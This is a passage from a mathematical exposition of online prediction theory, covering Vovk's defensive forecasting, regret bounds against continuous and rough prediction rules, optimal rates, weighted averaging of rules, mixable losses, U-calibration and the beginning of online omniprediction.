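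In each phase between restarts, Predictor uses the compact algorithm with predictions from $C_2$. In the last phase it does as well as $D'$ in the long run, and therefore as well as $D$, which completes the proof of the deterministic theorem.

### Distributions as predictions

In the randomised theorem, the predictions are distributions, and the expected loss is always convex in the distribution. If the original predictions come from a compact set $C$, the distributions on $C$ form a compact convex set under weak convergence. The proof for compact spaces applies directly because it does not require a Fréchet space.

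Under 0/1 loss, the continuous choice function is again the ramp, which now gives the probability of predicting 1. Another possibility is a smooth best response, which *Sample Efficient Omniprediction and Downstream Swap Regret for Non-Linear Losses* (2025) borrows from behavioural economics. In its usual form, each prediction receives a probability proportional to $e^{-\eta\ell}$, where $\ell$ is its expected loss and $\eta$ is a positive number. With a forecast of $p$, the probability of predicting 1 is

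$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\eta(2p - 1)}}.$$

The shortfall is at most about $0.28/\eta$, so $\eta = 28$ limits it to about 0.01. Unlike the ramp, this function randomises at least slightly for every forecast. According to *Forecasting for Swap Regret for All Downstream Agents* (2024), Kakade and Foster, and later Foster and Hart, had already given guarantees for players who respond smoothly to smoothly calibrated forecasts.

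Remote predictions need different treatment because the original prediction space may not contain averages. Vovk uses the improved rival described earlier, which may replace a remote draw with $\gamma_0$. The rival keeps a draw $g$ with probability $w(g)$, where $w$ is again continuous, equal to 1 on $C_1$ and 0 outside $C_2$, so the rival's distribution still changes continuously with the datum.

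With the same restarts as before, Predictor's average expected loss is in the long run no greater than that of any continuous randomised rule. Applying the law of the iterated logarithm to Predictor's draws and to those of the improved rival shows that the same holds for actual losses with probability one.

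## How fast does the excess loss shrink, and what does the algorithm cost to run?

The regret bound in the proof of the deterministic theorem contains the norm of a function that approximates the rival rule's loss. That norm can be arbitrarily large, so Predictor's excess loss may shrink quickly relative to simple rules but take a very long time to shrink relative to complicated ones.

### No rate holds for every continuous rule

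A continuous rule can pass through any finite number of points with distinct data. Suppose the outcomes are 0 or 1, the predictions are numbers in $[0,1]$, and the loss is absolute. If Reality chooses $N$ distinct data in $[0,1]$ and always announces the bit farther from the prediction, Predictor loses at least $N/2$ in total, while a continuous rule through the $N$ points loses nothing. So for every algorithm and every $N$, there is a continuous rule against which the average regret after $N$ rounds is at least $1/2$.

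This does not contradict universal consistency, because the rule depends on $N$, whereas the definition keeps the rule fixed as the game goes on.

Nor is there a common rate up to a constant, such as $C_D/\sqrt{N}$, where only $C_D$ depends on the rule. A small change in Reality's strategy shows this. Take any numbers $\epsilon_1 \ge \epsilon_2 \ge \cdots$ that start at $1/2$ or less and go to zero, as slowly as we like. Reality plays $x_n = 1/n$ and again announces the bit farther from the prediction. Let $D(1/n)$ be $1/2 + \epsilon_n$ if $y_n = 1$ and $1/2 - \epsilon_n$ if $y_n = 0$, connect these points with line segments, and set $D(0) = 1/2$. The rule is continuous at 0 because $\epsilon_n$ goes to zero. In round $n$ it loses $1/2 - \epsilon_n$, which is at least $\epsilon_n$ less than Predictor loses. The average regret against this single rule is therefore at least $\epsilon_N$ for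 every $N$. With $\epsilon_n = 1/(2 + \ln n)$, the average regret is still above 0.06 after a million rounds and above 0.03 after a trillion.

### A bound for rules of finite norm

A rate is possible only against a smaller class of rivals. Vovk obtains one for compact spaces and a continuous loss that is convex in the prediction. He chooses an RKHS of functions of the datum and the outcome, and writes $\lambda_D(x,y) = \lambda(x, D(x), y)$ for the loss of the rule $D$. The algorithm from the previous section then guarantees

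$$R_N(D) \le \sqrt{c_\lambda^2 + 4c_F^2}\,\bigl(\|\lambda_D\| + 1\bigr)\sqrt{N} + 1$$

for all $N$ and all rules $D$. The constants are:

- $c_\lambda$, the difference between the largest and the smallest possible loss.
- $c_F$, the largest value that a function with norm 1 in the RKHS can take.
- $\|\lambda_D\|$, the norm of the rule's loss in the RKHS. If the loss is not in the space, the norm counts as infinite and the bound is empty.

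This is the regret bound from the previous section with its constant made explicit. The term $2\epsilon N$ is gone because the rule's loss now belongs to the RKHS and needs no approximation.

Suppose $c_\lambda$ and $c_F$ are 1 and the rule's loss has norm 3. The bound is then about $8.94\sqrt{N} + 1$. The average excess loss is at most 0.09 after 10,000 rounds, and the bound on this average falls to 0.01 after about 800,000 rounds. Predictor doesn't need to know the number of rounds or the norm.

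The bound depends on the norm of the rule's loss, which can be hard to relate to the rule itself. Vovk notes that in Sobolev spaces, where the norm measures the size of a function's values and slopes, the loss has a finite norm if the rule does and the loss function is smooth enough.

Square loss allows a bound in terms of the rule itself. If the outcomes lie between $-Y$ and $Y$, Vovk proves in his paper on regression that some algorithm guarantees

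$$R_N(D) \le 2Y\sqrt{c_F^2 + 1}\,\bigl(\|D\| + Y\bigr)\sqrt{N},$$

where the RKHS now contains functions of the datum only. One such space on $[0,1]$ has the squared norm $\int f^2 + \int (f')^2$, for which $c_F \approx 1.15$. With $Y = 1$, the bound gives the following numbers.

| Rule | Norm | Rounds until the bound on average regret reaches 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 1.15 | 4,300 |
| $\sin 2\pi x$ | 4.5 | 28,000 |
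| $\sin 20\pi x$ | 44.4 | 1.9 million |

The third rule has ten times as many waves as the second, which makes its norm about ten times as large. The number of rounds grows roughly as the square of the norm.

Additional coordinates increase the bound much more. Multiplying the kernels of the separate coordinates gives a kernel for vectors, and the norm of a product of one-coordinate functions is then the product of their norms. For data with ten coordinates, the product of ten waves $\sin 2\pi x_i$ has a norm of about 3.4 million. The bound falls to 0.1 only after more than $10^{16}$ rounds, so it has no practical use for this rule.

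### Faster progress when some rule predicts well

These bounds allow for large errors in every round. If some rule predicts well, Predictor's errors also become small, and Vovk has a second bound for square loss that takes this into account. With $A = \sqrt{c_F^2 + 1}\,(\|D\| + Y)$, it is

$$R_N(D) \le 2A\sqrt{L_N(D) + A^2} + 2A^2.$$

If the rule has zero loss, Predictor's total loss always stays below $4A^2$, so its average loss is below $4A^2/N$. For the rule $x$ in the table, $4A^2$ is about 43.

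We can see the reason in the cloud-cover example from the previous section, where the predictor's total loss stopped at 1.32. The forecasting algorithm guarantees that the squared norm of the summed errors is at most

$$\sum_{n=1}^N (y_n - p_n)^2\bigl((1-2p_n)^2 + 1\bigr).$$

In the worst case, each term is 2 and the sum is $2N$. The regret bound against a rule that predicts this weather perfectly is then $2.43\sqrt{2N}$, or 343 after 10,000 rounds. The actual terms are zero from round 6 on, so the sum stays at 2.34. Using 2.34 in place of $2N$ gives a bound of 3.7 for every $N$, less than three times the actual regret.

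### The price of random draws

For a loss that isn't convex, Predictor draws its predictions from distributions, and luck adds to the regret. Vovk uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of bounded random terms is likely to be from its expected value. For any number of rounds $N$ fixed in advance, any $\delta$ between 0 and 1 and any randomised rule, the regret bound holds with probability at least $1 - \delta$ if we add

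$$c_\lambda\sqrt{2\ln\frac{1}{\delta}}\,\sqrt{N}.$$

The norm in the bound is now the norm of the rule's expected loss. In the example with norm 3, requiring the bound to hold with 99% probability adds about 0.03 to the bound on average regret after 10,000 rounds, for a total of 0.12.

Vovk considers this bound unfair to Predictor, because it combines Predictor's worst luck with the rival's best luck. Comparing only expected losses would not be a good substitute, since that would ignore how much the actual losses are likely to vary. Against a deterministic rule, only Predictor's draws matter, so Hoeffding's inequality gives an additional term half as large.

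### Rough rules

Many continuous rules have infinite norm in the usual spaces because they are too rough. A function has Hölder exponent $h$ if, roughly, moving its argument by a small distance $t$ changes its value by about $t^h$. Functions in ordinary calculus have exponent 1. A typical path of Brownian motion, the standard model of continuous random movement, has exponent $1/2$. On an interval, the standard Hilbert spaces only cover functions with exponents above $1/2$.

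Vovk, in *Competing with wild prediction rules*, replaces the Hilbert space with a Banach space, which has a norm but may lack an inner product. His method requires that the unit ball have no very flat areas. For some $p \ge 2$, the midpoint of any two points on the unit sphere at distance $\epsilon$ from each other must lie at least $(\epsilon/2)^p/p$ inside the sphere. Hilbert spaces satisfy this with $p = 2$, and a larger $p$ allows flatter balls. For square loss with outcomes between $-Y$ and $Y$, Vovk's algorithm then guarantees

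$$\frac{R_N(D)}{N} \le 40Y\sqrt{c_F^2 + 1}\,\bigl(\|D\| + Y\bigr)N^{-1/p}.$$

The exponent comes from how fast the vector of summed errors can grow. In a Hilbert space, a step of length 1 at right angles to a vector of length $r$ adds about $1/(2r)$ to its length, so after $N$ such steps the length is about $\sqrt{N}$. In the spaces needed for rough rules, however Predictor chooses its prediction, a step can add on the order of $r^{-1/(p-1)}$. The length can then reach the order of $N^{1-1/p}$, and dividing by $N$ gives the rate $N^{-1/p}$.

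The factor 40 can be reduced, but even Vovk's sharper bound is 5.89 times the Hilbert-space bound when $p = 2$.

A function $f$ is Hölder continuous of order $s$ if $|f(x) - f(x')|$ is at most a constant times $|x - x'|^s$. When the prediction rule is such a function on an interval, with $s \le 1/2$, the average regret shrinks almost as fast as $N^{-s}$. When $x$ has $m$ coordinates, the exponent $s$ becomes $s/m$. Halving a bound of order $N^{-1/2}$ takes four times as many rounds, while halving one of order $N^{-1/4}$ takes 16 times as many and halving one of order $N^{-1/10}$ takes 1,024 times as many. The rate $N^{-1/10}$ is about what rules of order close to 1 give with ten coordinates.

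### Are these rates the best possible?

The $\sqrt{N}$ in the Hilbert-space bound cannot be improved in general, and for square loss even the leading constant $2Yc_F\|D\|$ is optimal. Vovk proves this with a tent-shaped kernel on the real line. Reality plays $x_n = 2n$, so the tents around the data do not overlap, and announces $Y$ or $-Y$, whichever has the opposite sign to the prediction. Predictor loses at least $Y^2$ per round. The rival rule has a tent of height $\alpha Y$ at each datum, pointing towards the outcome, and loses only $(1-\alpha)^2Y^2$ per round. Since the tents are orthogonal in the RKHS, the rule's norm is $\alpha Y\sqrt{N}/c_F$. If the norm has to equal a given number $d$, then $\alpha = c_F d/(Y\sqrt{N})$, and Predictor's regret is at least

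$$(2\alpha - \alpha^2)Y^2N = 2Yc_F d\sqrt{N} - c_F^2d^2.$$

This proof needs data points that stay far apart relative to the width of the tents. If the data stay in an interval and the kernel is fixed and continuous, the tents soon overlap, and faster rates may be possible. Vovk left open whether his rate was optimal for rough rules, and he had evidence only near $s = 1/2$. If the rival rule is a Brownian path and Predictor sees its values with random noise, even the best statistical method for this process has an excess loss of order $N^{-1/2}$ per round. Averaging over more past observations reduces the noise, but it also brings in older observations, and the path has moved further since those were made.

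Rakhlin and Sridharan (2015), in *Online Nonparametric Regression with General Loss Functions*, settled these questions up to logarithmic factors. They start from the smallest regret that any predictor can guarantee against a given family of rules, rather than from an algorithm. This regret is defined for a known number of rounds in which the predictor and its opponent both play optimally.

Their measure of a family's size uses binary trees of data, like the Littlestone trees described earlier. A rule assigns a prediction to the datum at every node. A list of trees filled with numbers covers the family at scale $\beta$ if, for every rule in the family and every path, some tree on the list has numbers within an average distance $\beta$ of the rule's predictions along that path. The sequential entropy at scale $\beta$ is the logarithm of the length of the shortest covering list, for the data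 tree that makes this length greatest.

If the sequential entropy grows like $\beta^{-r}$ as $\beta$ shrinks, the optimal average regret is of order

- $N^{-1/2}$ for absolute loss and $N^{-2/(2+r)}$ for square loss, if $r < 2$;
- $N^{-1/r}$ for both losses, if $r > 2$.

For square loss and $r < 2$, the matching lower bound holds for a slightly modified family with the same entropy growth. For rules of smoothness $s$ on an interval, $r$ is $1/s$. The table compares the resulting rates with Vovk's, ignoring logarithmic factors and arbitrarily small changes in the exponent.

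| Smoothness $s$ | Vovk's forecasting bounds, square loss | Optimal, square loss | Optimal, absolute loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $N^{-1/2}$ | $N^{-4/5}$ | $N^{-1/2}$ |
| 1 | $N^{-1/2}$ | $N^{-2/3}$ | $N^{-1/2}$ |
| 1/2 | $N^{-1/2}$ | $N^{-1/2}$ | $N^{-1/2}$ |
| 1/4 | $N^{-1/4}$ | $N^{-1/4}$ | $N^{-1/4}$ |

The forecasting bounds are therefore close to optimal for rough rules, but not for smooth rules under square loss. With a million rounds and $s = 1$, the forecasting bound is 0.001 and the optimum is 0.0001, ignoring constants. The gap is even larger for constant rules. Perdomo and Recht use the general method to derive a regret bound of $2\sqrt{2N}$ against the best constant under square loss with outcomes 0 and 1, which is about 2,800 after a million rounds. The running average of past outcomes has a regret of at most 60 over the same number of rounds.

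Two strategies for Reality show why the rates in the table change form at $s = 1/2$. In the first, Reality spreads $N$ data evenly over the interval and always announces the bit farther from the prediction. A rule of order $s$ can move up or down by about $N^{-s}$ between neighbouring data, so in every round it can be closer to the outcome than the constant prediction $1/2$ is, by an amount of order $N^{-s}$. Reality can therefore force an average regret of order $N^{-s}$ under either loss, so no algorithm can essentially improve on Vovk's rate for rough rules.

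In the second strategy, Reality divides the interval into $K$ cells, visits each $N/K$ times and tosses a fair coin for each outcome. The share of 1s in a cell will typically differ from $1/2$ by about $\sqrt{K/N}$. Under square loss, a rule that matches these shares gains about $K/N$ per round. More cells mean a larger gain, but the rule must then vary by about $\sqrt{K/N}$ between neighbouring cells, and its smoothness allows only about $K^{-s}$. These two amounts are equal when $K$ is $N^{1/(2s+1)}$, and the gain is then $N^{-2s/(2s+1)}$, the optimal rate for smooth rules. For $s < 1/2$, the first strategy causes a larger excess loss than the second. Under absolute loss, a single cell is enough for a gain of $N^{-1/2}$ per round, because one of the constant rules 0 and 1 gains that much by chance.

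Vovk's two methods, forecasting and averaging over rules, gave different bounds, and he asked whether a unified view of them was possible. Rakhlin and Sridharan (2014), in *Online Nonparametric Regression*, take up this question for square loss and also describe a predictor that achieves the optimal rates. In each round it considers all trees of data for the remaining rounds, assigns coin tosses to their branches, and computes how well the best rule could fit both the past and these tosses. It then chooses the prediction with the smallest worst-case sum of present loss and future regret. This computation is not generally feasible, so knowing the optimal rates does not by itself provide a usable algorithm.

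### The cost of a round

The forecasting algorithm is much simpler to run. With two outcomes, it has to find one root of Skeptic's bet $S_n(p)$ per round, and halving the interval thirty times locates the root to within a billionth. Perdomo and Recht point out that an approximate root is enough, because the regret bound is still of order $\sqrt{N}$ if the error in $S_n(p_n)$ shrinks like a suitable power of $1/n$.

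The algorithm spends most of its time evaluating the bet. With a kernel, $S_n(p)$ is a sum over all past rounds, so the algorithm must store every past datum and error, and each round takes longer than the one before. Over $N$ rounds it computes about $N^2/2$ similarities between data. For the 800,000 rounds in the earlier example, this is about $3.2 \cdot 10^{11}$ similarities, which takes about five minutes at a billion per second. Ten times as many rounds would take about nine hours. If the kernel's dependence on the datum can't be separated from its dependence on the forecast, the algorithm has to repeat the sum for each halving.

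Under square loss, Predictor does not need to search if the bet is linear in the prediction, as in the cloud-cover example. The bet is also linear in Vovk's algorithm for the second of his square-loss bounds. His algorithm for the first has an additional term that makes the equation for the prediction cubic.

With a finite list of $d$ features, each evaluation of the bet takes on the order of $d$ steps, however long the game has lasted. $S_n(p)$ is the inner product of the present features with the summed errors, so Predictor only has to store that sum, a vector with $d$ coordinates, and update it after each round. For example, Perdomo and Recht use the features $1$, $p$ and the coordinates of $x$ to compete with linear rules under square loss. If the data and the rules' weight vectors have length at most 1, the regret is at most $6\sqrt{3N}$, or about 0.10 per round after 10,000 rounds.

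With enough features, Predictor can also approximate a universal kernel. The Gaussian kernel with $\sigma = 0.3$ is an infinite sum of products of powers, and on $[0,1]$ the first 50 terms match it to within a millionth. After 800,000 rounds, a sum over 50 features takes less computation than one over 800,000 past data points. With three coordinates, however, 50 powers in each would require 125,000 features, and four coordinates would require more than six million. Predictor would also have to keep adding features to remain universally consistent, since no finite list is enough for all continuous rules.

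### More than two outcomes

With many outcomes, Ky Fan's theorem guarantees that Forecaster has a suitable distribution but gives no fast way to find it. Halving an interval no longer works, and the search becomes a fixed-point problem. Forecaster could try all distributions whose probabilities are multiples of 0.01, but there are 5,151 of them for three outcomes and about 4.3 trillion for ten.

A hardness result suggests that no method avoids this difficulty in general. In 2012 Elad Hazan and Sham Kakade showed that an efficient algorithm for weak calibration (the smooth calibration described earlier) would give an efficient algorithm for finding approximate Nash equilibria. These are situations in a game where no player can gain much by changing strategy alone. Computer scientists generally believe that no efficient algorithm for finding them exists.

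Universal consistency requires less than weak calibration, because Predictor's own loss is the only function of the forecast in the chain of comparisons. The hardness result therefore does not show that universally consistent prediction is hard. Under square loss, for instance, the best prediction depends only on the forecast's mean, so Vovk's algorithms have to find only one number per round, even though the outcome can be any number between $-Y$ and $Y$.

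## Are forecasts needed, or can the rules be combined directly?

Predictor can be universally consistent without forecasting anything. It can average the predictions of the rival rules, giving more weight to rules that have lost less. In 2006, Vovk used Kalnishkan and Vyugin's Weak Aggregating Algorithm to obtain several results this way, some of which cover rival rules that are not continuous functions of the datum. An advantage of forecasting is that one stream of forecasts can serve many people with different loss functions.

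### Averaging the rules

Suppose the data, predictions and outcomes come from compact metric spaces, the prediction space is convex, and the loss is continuous and convex in the prediction. There are uncountably many continuous rules, but there is a countable list $D_1, D_2, \ldots$ such that for every continuous rule $D$ and every $\epsilon > 0$, some $D_k$ differs from $D$ by at most $\epsilon$ at every datum. If data and predictions are numbers in $[0,1]$, the list can consist of all piecewise linear rules whose corners have rational coordinates.

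Predictor gives each rule $D_k$ a positive prior weight $q_k$, such as $2^{-k}$, so that the weights sum to 1. In round $n$ it computes

$$w_k = q_k \exp\left(-\frac{L_{n-1}(D_k)}{\sqrt{n}}\right), \qquad p_k = \frac{w_k}{w_1 + w_2 + \cdots}, \qquad \gamma_n = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} p_k D_k(x_n),$$

and announces $\gamma_n$. Because of the $\sqrt{n}$, a given difference in loss matters less as the game goes on. A rule that has lost 10 more than another has its weight reduced by a factor of $e$ relative to the other in round 100, but only by about 10% in round 10,000.

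If the loss never exceeds $L$ in absolute value, then for every $N$ and every rule on the list,

$$L_N \le L_N(D_k) + \left(L^2 e^L + \ln\frac{1}{q_k}\right)\sqrt{N}.$$

To prove this, define for any $\eta > 0$ the quantity

$$M_\eta(n) = -\frac{1}{\eta}\ln\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} q_k\, e^{-\eta L_n(D_k)}.$$

This is a kind of average of the rules' total losses in which small losses count most. In round $n$ we use $\eta = 1/\sqrt{n}$. If rule $D_k$ loses $\ell_k$ in this round, then

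$$M_\eta(n) - M_\eta(n-1) = -\frac{1}{\eta}\ln\sum_k p_k e^{-\eta\ell_k} \ge \sum_k p_k\ell_k - \frac{\eta}{2}L^2e^L.$$

The inequality follows from $e^{-t} \le 1 - t + \tfrac{t^2}{2}e^{|t|}$ and $\ln t \le t - 1$. Predictor's loss is at most $\sum_k p_k\ell_k$ by convexity, so it exceeds the growth of $M_\eta$ by at most $L^2e^L/(2\sqrt{n})$. These excesses sum to at most $L^2e^L\sqrt{N}$.

The value of $\eta$ falls from each round to the next. This can only increase $M_\eta(n)$, since a smaller $\eta$ puts less emphasis on the smallest losses. The growth over all rounds is therefore at most $M_\eta(N)$ with $\eta = 1/\sqrt{N}$. Dropping all terms but one from the sum in its definition gives

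$$M_{1/\sqrt{N}}(N) \le L_N(D_k) + \sqrt{N}\ln\frac{1}{q_k},$$

which completes the proof. Vovk notes that the factor $e^L$ is crude. Hoeffding's inequality removes it, and for losses between 0 and 1 it replaces $L^2e^L$ with $1/4$.

Universal consistency follows quickly. Given a continuous rule $D$ and an $\epsilon > 0$, choose a rule $D_k$ so close to $D$ that their losses never differ by more than $\epsilon$. Then

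$$\frac{R_N(D)}{N} \le \left(L^2e^L + \ln\frac{1}{q_k}\right)\frac{1}{\sqrt{N}} + \epsilon,$$

so the upper limit of the average regret is at most $\epsilon$, for every $\epsilon$. If the loss is not convex, Predictor averages distributions instead of predictions. For spaces that are not compact, Vovk again uses Remover's sets.

The weights can change slowly. In the cloud-cover example, the rule $x$ loses 0.04 per round under square loss and the rule $(x-0.2)/0.6$ loses nothing. If their prior weights are $1/2$ and $1/2000$ respectively, the perfect rule outweighs the other only when $0.04(n-1)/\sqrt{n}$ exceeds $\ln 1000$, after about 30,000 rounds. By contrast, the kernel algorithm in the earlier example made no errors from round 6 on.

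### Rules that use the whole past but not the clock

The proof never uses the structure of the datum, so the datum can be the entire history, again with placeholders for the rounds before the game. Vovk calls a rule on this compact space of histories stationary, because its prediction depends on the history but not on the round number. The continuous stationary rules also have a countable dense list, so the algorithm works for them unchanged.

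As with the finite histories discussed earlier, a rule that could use the round number could predict every outcome perfectly. The placeholders show when the game began, so a stationary rule can count rounds to some extent. But to within any given accuracy, a continuous rule on this compact space depends only on the last $m$ rounds, for some $m$. Once the game has lasted longer than $m$ rounds, when it began has little effect on the rule's predictions.

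Vovk considers stationarity a natural restriction on the rules, since the origin of time is usually arbitrary. The world they predict need not be stationary. A stationary rule can follow a trend or react to a one-off event, and it can use the season if the data contain the date.

The Weak Aggregating Algorithm is continuous but not stationary, because its predictions depend on the round number and each rule's total loss so far. Vovk argues that no universal predictor can be both. Suppose $D$ were a continuous stationary predictor that competes with all continuous stationary rules. Let $f$ be a continuous map that moves every prediction to a different one. Then $f(D)$ is also a continuous stationary rule, and Reality can choose outcomes that favour it over $D$, so $D$ fails to compete with one of those rules.

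As it stands, this argument does not apply to his theorem, which requires a convex prediction space. His example of a space with such a map is a circle, which can be rotated but is not convex. On a compact convex set in a Banach space, every continuous map from the set to itself maps some prediction to itself, by Schauder's fixed-point theorem.

The conclusion is still correct in the simplest convex case, for a different reason. Suppose there are no data, the outcomes are 0 or 1, the predictions are numbers in $[0,1]$, and the loss is absolute. For some $m$, the predictions of $D$ are always within 0.1 of a function $D_m$ of the last $m$ outcomes. In each round, Reality can compute $D_m$ and announce the bit farther from its value. That bit is at least 0.4 away from the prediction of $D$. Reality's choice depends only on the last $m$ outcomes, so it is a continuous stationary rule with zero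 loss. The average regret of $D$ against this rule therefore never falls below 0.4. A universal predictor must be able to use ever longer stretches of past outcomes.

### Discontinuous rules at finite precision

In *Competing with Markov prediction strategies*, Vovk drops the continuity requirement but limits the information the competing rules receive. Let $\phi_m(x)$ be an $m$-bit approximation of the datum $x$, such as the first $m$ binary digits of a number in $[0,1]$. Vovk constructs a predictor that competes with every rule $D$, continuous or not, when $D$ is applied to $\phi_m(x_n)$ instead of $x_n$. For every $D$ and every $m$, the predictor's average regret against this coarser version of $D$ is at most $2^{-m}$ from some round on. This round depends on $D$ and $m$ but not on Reality's moves.

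The predictor is again the Weak Aggregating Algorithm. Its list now contains the countably many rules that use only $m$ bits, for some $m$, and take their predictions from a fixed countable dense set. The theorem requires a bounded loss that is convex and uniformly continuous in the prediction, but not distances between data or any structure on the outcomes. If the data space is compact and $\phi_m(x)$ converges uniformly to $x$, the theorem also covers continuous rules that use the exact datum.

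The result is compatible with the game with thresholds, but it limits where Reality's threshold can be. Against the nearest-neighbour method, the threshold was $1/4$. Against Vovk's predictor, it cannot be $1/4$ or any other fraction whose denominator is a power of 2, because finitely many binary digits of a datum show which side of such a threshold it is on. A rule based on those digits would predict perfectly, and Predictor would have to match it while losing at least 1 per round, which is impossible.

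Vovk leaves open how many rounds are needed in general, but an example suggests that the number can be very large. Ten bits divide the data into 1,024 groups. If a rule can predict any of 100 values in each group, there are $100^{1024}$ rules. With equal prior weights, $\ln(1/q_k)$ is about 4,716. For losses between 0 and 1, the bound on average regret then reaches 0.1 only after about 2.2 billion rounds. If Predictor knew the number of rounds in advance, it could replace $\sqrt{n}$ with a suitable constant and reach the same bound after about 240,000 rounds.

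### Which route is better?

Averaging is the more flexible of the two methods. It works for any competing rules that a countable list can approximate, including rules with jumps and rules that use the whole past. Its proof is also shorter, since it needs no kernels or minimax theorem. Both methods require convexity or a substitute for it, which randomising provides.

Averaging also gives an explicit formula for the prediction, whereas a forecaster has to search for a root or a fixed point. But the formula has infinitely many terms, and even a good approximation can require a great many rules. Consider rules from $[0,1]$ to $[0,1]$ with slopes between $-1$ and $1$. Each is within 0.1 of a piecewise linear rule that has corners at multiples of 0.1 and rises by 0.1, falls by 0.1 or stays level between corners. There are up to $11 \cdot 3^{10}$ of these piecewise linear rules, or about 650,000.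 For an accuracy of 0.05, the same construction gives up to 73 billion. In round 10,000, the kernel algorithm compares the present datum with the 9,999 earlier ones and doesn't need to list any rules.

The regret bounds also measure different things. The term $\ln(1/q_k)$ depends on where a rule comes in a list that someone has to choose, so it is large even for a simple rule if that rule comes late. The norm in the forecasting bound measures properties of the rule itself, such as how steep it is, although it also depends on the choice of kernel.

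Averaging weights the rules by how well they have done under one loss function, so a user with another loss function has to run the algorithm again. The weights also don't directly give the chance of rain. Forecasting produces probabilities that anyone can use, whatever their loss function.

### The best bounds for finite lists

For a finite list of rules or experts, some loss functions allow much smaller regret than $\sqrt{N}$. A loss is $\eta$-mixable if, for any predictions $g_1, g_2, \ldots$ with weights $p_1, p_2, \ldots$, there is a single prediction $\gamma$ such that

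$$e^{-\eta\lambda(\gamma, y)} \ge \sum_k p_k e^{-\eta\lambda(g_k, y)} \quad \text{for every outcome } y.$$

For outcomes 0 and 1, square loss is 2-mixable and logarithmic loss is 1-mixable. For an $\eta$-mixable loss, the Aggregating Algorithm weights each expert by $e^{-\eta L}$, where $L$ is the expert's total loss, and announces a prediction of the kind that mixability guarantees exists. With $K$ experts, its regret never exceeds $(\ln K)/\eta$, and no algorithm can guarantee a smaller constant. In the cloud-cover example with the same prior weights, the perfect rule would outweigh the rule $x$ from round 88 on.

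Defensive forecasting achieves the same bound, as Vovk shows in *Defensive forecasting for optimal prediction with expert advice*. Let Skeptic's capital be

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp\bigl(\eta(L_n - L_n^{(k)})\bigr),$$

where $L_n^{(k)}$ is the total loss of expert $k$. The capital starts at 1. Suppose the loss is square loss, the forecast is $p$ and an expert predicts $p + u$. If the outcome is 1 with probability $p$, the expected factor by which that expert's term changes is

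$$e^{-\eta u^2}\left(p\,e^{2\eta(1-p)u} + (1-p)\,e^{-2\eta pu}\right) \le e^{\eta^2u^2/2 - \eta u^2},$$

by Hoeffding's inequality. This is at most 1 when $\eta \le 2$. The capital therefore comes from bets that Skeptic may make, and the bets depend continuously on $p$, so Forecaster can keep the capital from rising above 1. No term in the sum can then exceed $K$, and the regret against each expert is at most $(\ln K)/2$.

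The constant in the bound depends on how Predictor combines the experts' predictions. If Predictor uses exponential weights under square loss but announces the ordinary weighted mean, the bound becomes $2\ln K$. With 1,000 experts, this is 13.8 instead of 3.5.

The forecasting method also works when experts react to the prediction itself. For example, people often give probabilities too close to 0 or 1, so an expert could advise a more moderate version of the prediction Predictor is about to announce. As long as this advice depends continuously on the prediction, Skeptic's bets remain continuous and the proof still works. Vovk did not know whether the Aggregating Algorithm could handle such experts.

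### One stream of forecasts for many users

A loss function for probability forecasts is proper if announcing $p$ minimises the expected loss when the probability of 1 is $p$. Square loss and logarithmic loss are both proper. In 2009, Chernov and Vovk, in *Prediction with expert evaluators' advice*, used this property to compete under several loss functions at once. With $K$ experts and $M$ mixable proper losses, they let Skeptic's capital be the average of $KM$ terms, one for each pair of expert and loss. Since every loss is proper, all the terms are legitimate bets against the same forecast. The regret is then at most

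$$\frac{\ln(KM)}{\eta_m}$$

under the $m$th loss, if that loss is $\eta_m$-mixable. Serving both logarithmic and square loss adds only about 0.7 to the regret bound for the first and 0.35 to that for the second.

Vovk's accuracy theorem does not involve loss functions, so the same forecasts work for every user with a continuous convex loss and a suitable choice function. Forecaster doesn't need to know how many users there are or what they want.

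These forecasts have outcome indistinguishability for all continuous tests, meaning that in the long run no such test can distinguish the real outcomes from outcomes drawn from the forecasts. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced this notion in 2021. Perdomo and Recht stress that the outcomes need not be random. The property only lets us treat them, in retrospect, as if they had been coin tosses with the forecast probabilities.

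### U-calibration

Forecasts that do well under one loss function can harm a user who has a different one. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) gives a hypothetical example. It rains on half the days, and a forecaster always gives the probability of rain as 0 or 1 and is right on 80% of rainy days and 80% of dry days. The average square loss is 0.2, compared with 0.25 for always forecasting $1/2$.

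Suppose a user bets on rain or on dry weather every day. A bet on rain wins 0.9 if it rains and loses 0.1 if it does not. A bet on dry weather wins 0.1 if it stays dry and loses 0.9 if it rains. Someone who trusts the forecasts wins 0.3 per day on average, but always betting on rain would win 0.4. Betting on dry weather makes sense only if the probability of rain is below 0.1, but it rains 20% of the time when the forecast is 0. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that for any bounded proper loss, low regret under that loss can coexist with high regret under another.

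They therefore define the U-calibration error as the largest regret under any proper loss with values between $-1$ and $1$:

$$\sup_{\ell}\;\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl(\ell(p_n, y_n) - \ell(\beta, y_n)\bigr),$$

where $\beta$ is the overall frequency of 1s. This covers every user with bounded losses, because a user who always responds optimally to the forecasts has, in effect, a proper loss. If the error grows more slowly than $N$, no such user would have done noticeably better in the long run by acting on $\beta$ every time.

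It is enough to consider users with two possible actions who prefer one when the probability of rain is above some threshold $v$ and the other when it is below. Every bounded proper loss is essentially a weighted combination of these users' losses. If none of these users has high regret, no user does, up to a factor of 2.

Ordinary calibration limits every user's regret to four times the total calibration error. But calibration is harder to achieve than low regret for every user. No algorithm can guarantee a total calibration error below the order of $N^{0.528}$, whereas Kleinberg and colleagues give a randomised forecaster with an expected U-calibration error of order $\sqrt{N}$.

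Another of their examples shows why the two notions differ. Suppose half of $N$ outcomes are 1 and the forecast is always $1/2$. If each forecast is moved toward the actual outcome by a different tiny amount, no user does worse. But each forecast now occurs only once, so the frequency of 1s for that forecast is either 0 or 1, and the calibration error becomes about $N/2$.

With $K$ possible outcomes, Kleinberg and colleagues bound each user's expected regret by a quantity of order $K\sqrt{N}$. This bound does not cover the expected value of the largest regret among users.

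### Online omniprediction

U-calibration compares users only with constant forecasts. Online omniprediction brings back the data. For a class of losses and a class of rules, the omniprediction regret is the largest value of

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl(\ell(k_\ell(p_n), y_n) - \ell(D(x_n), y_n)\bigr)$$

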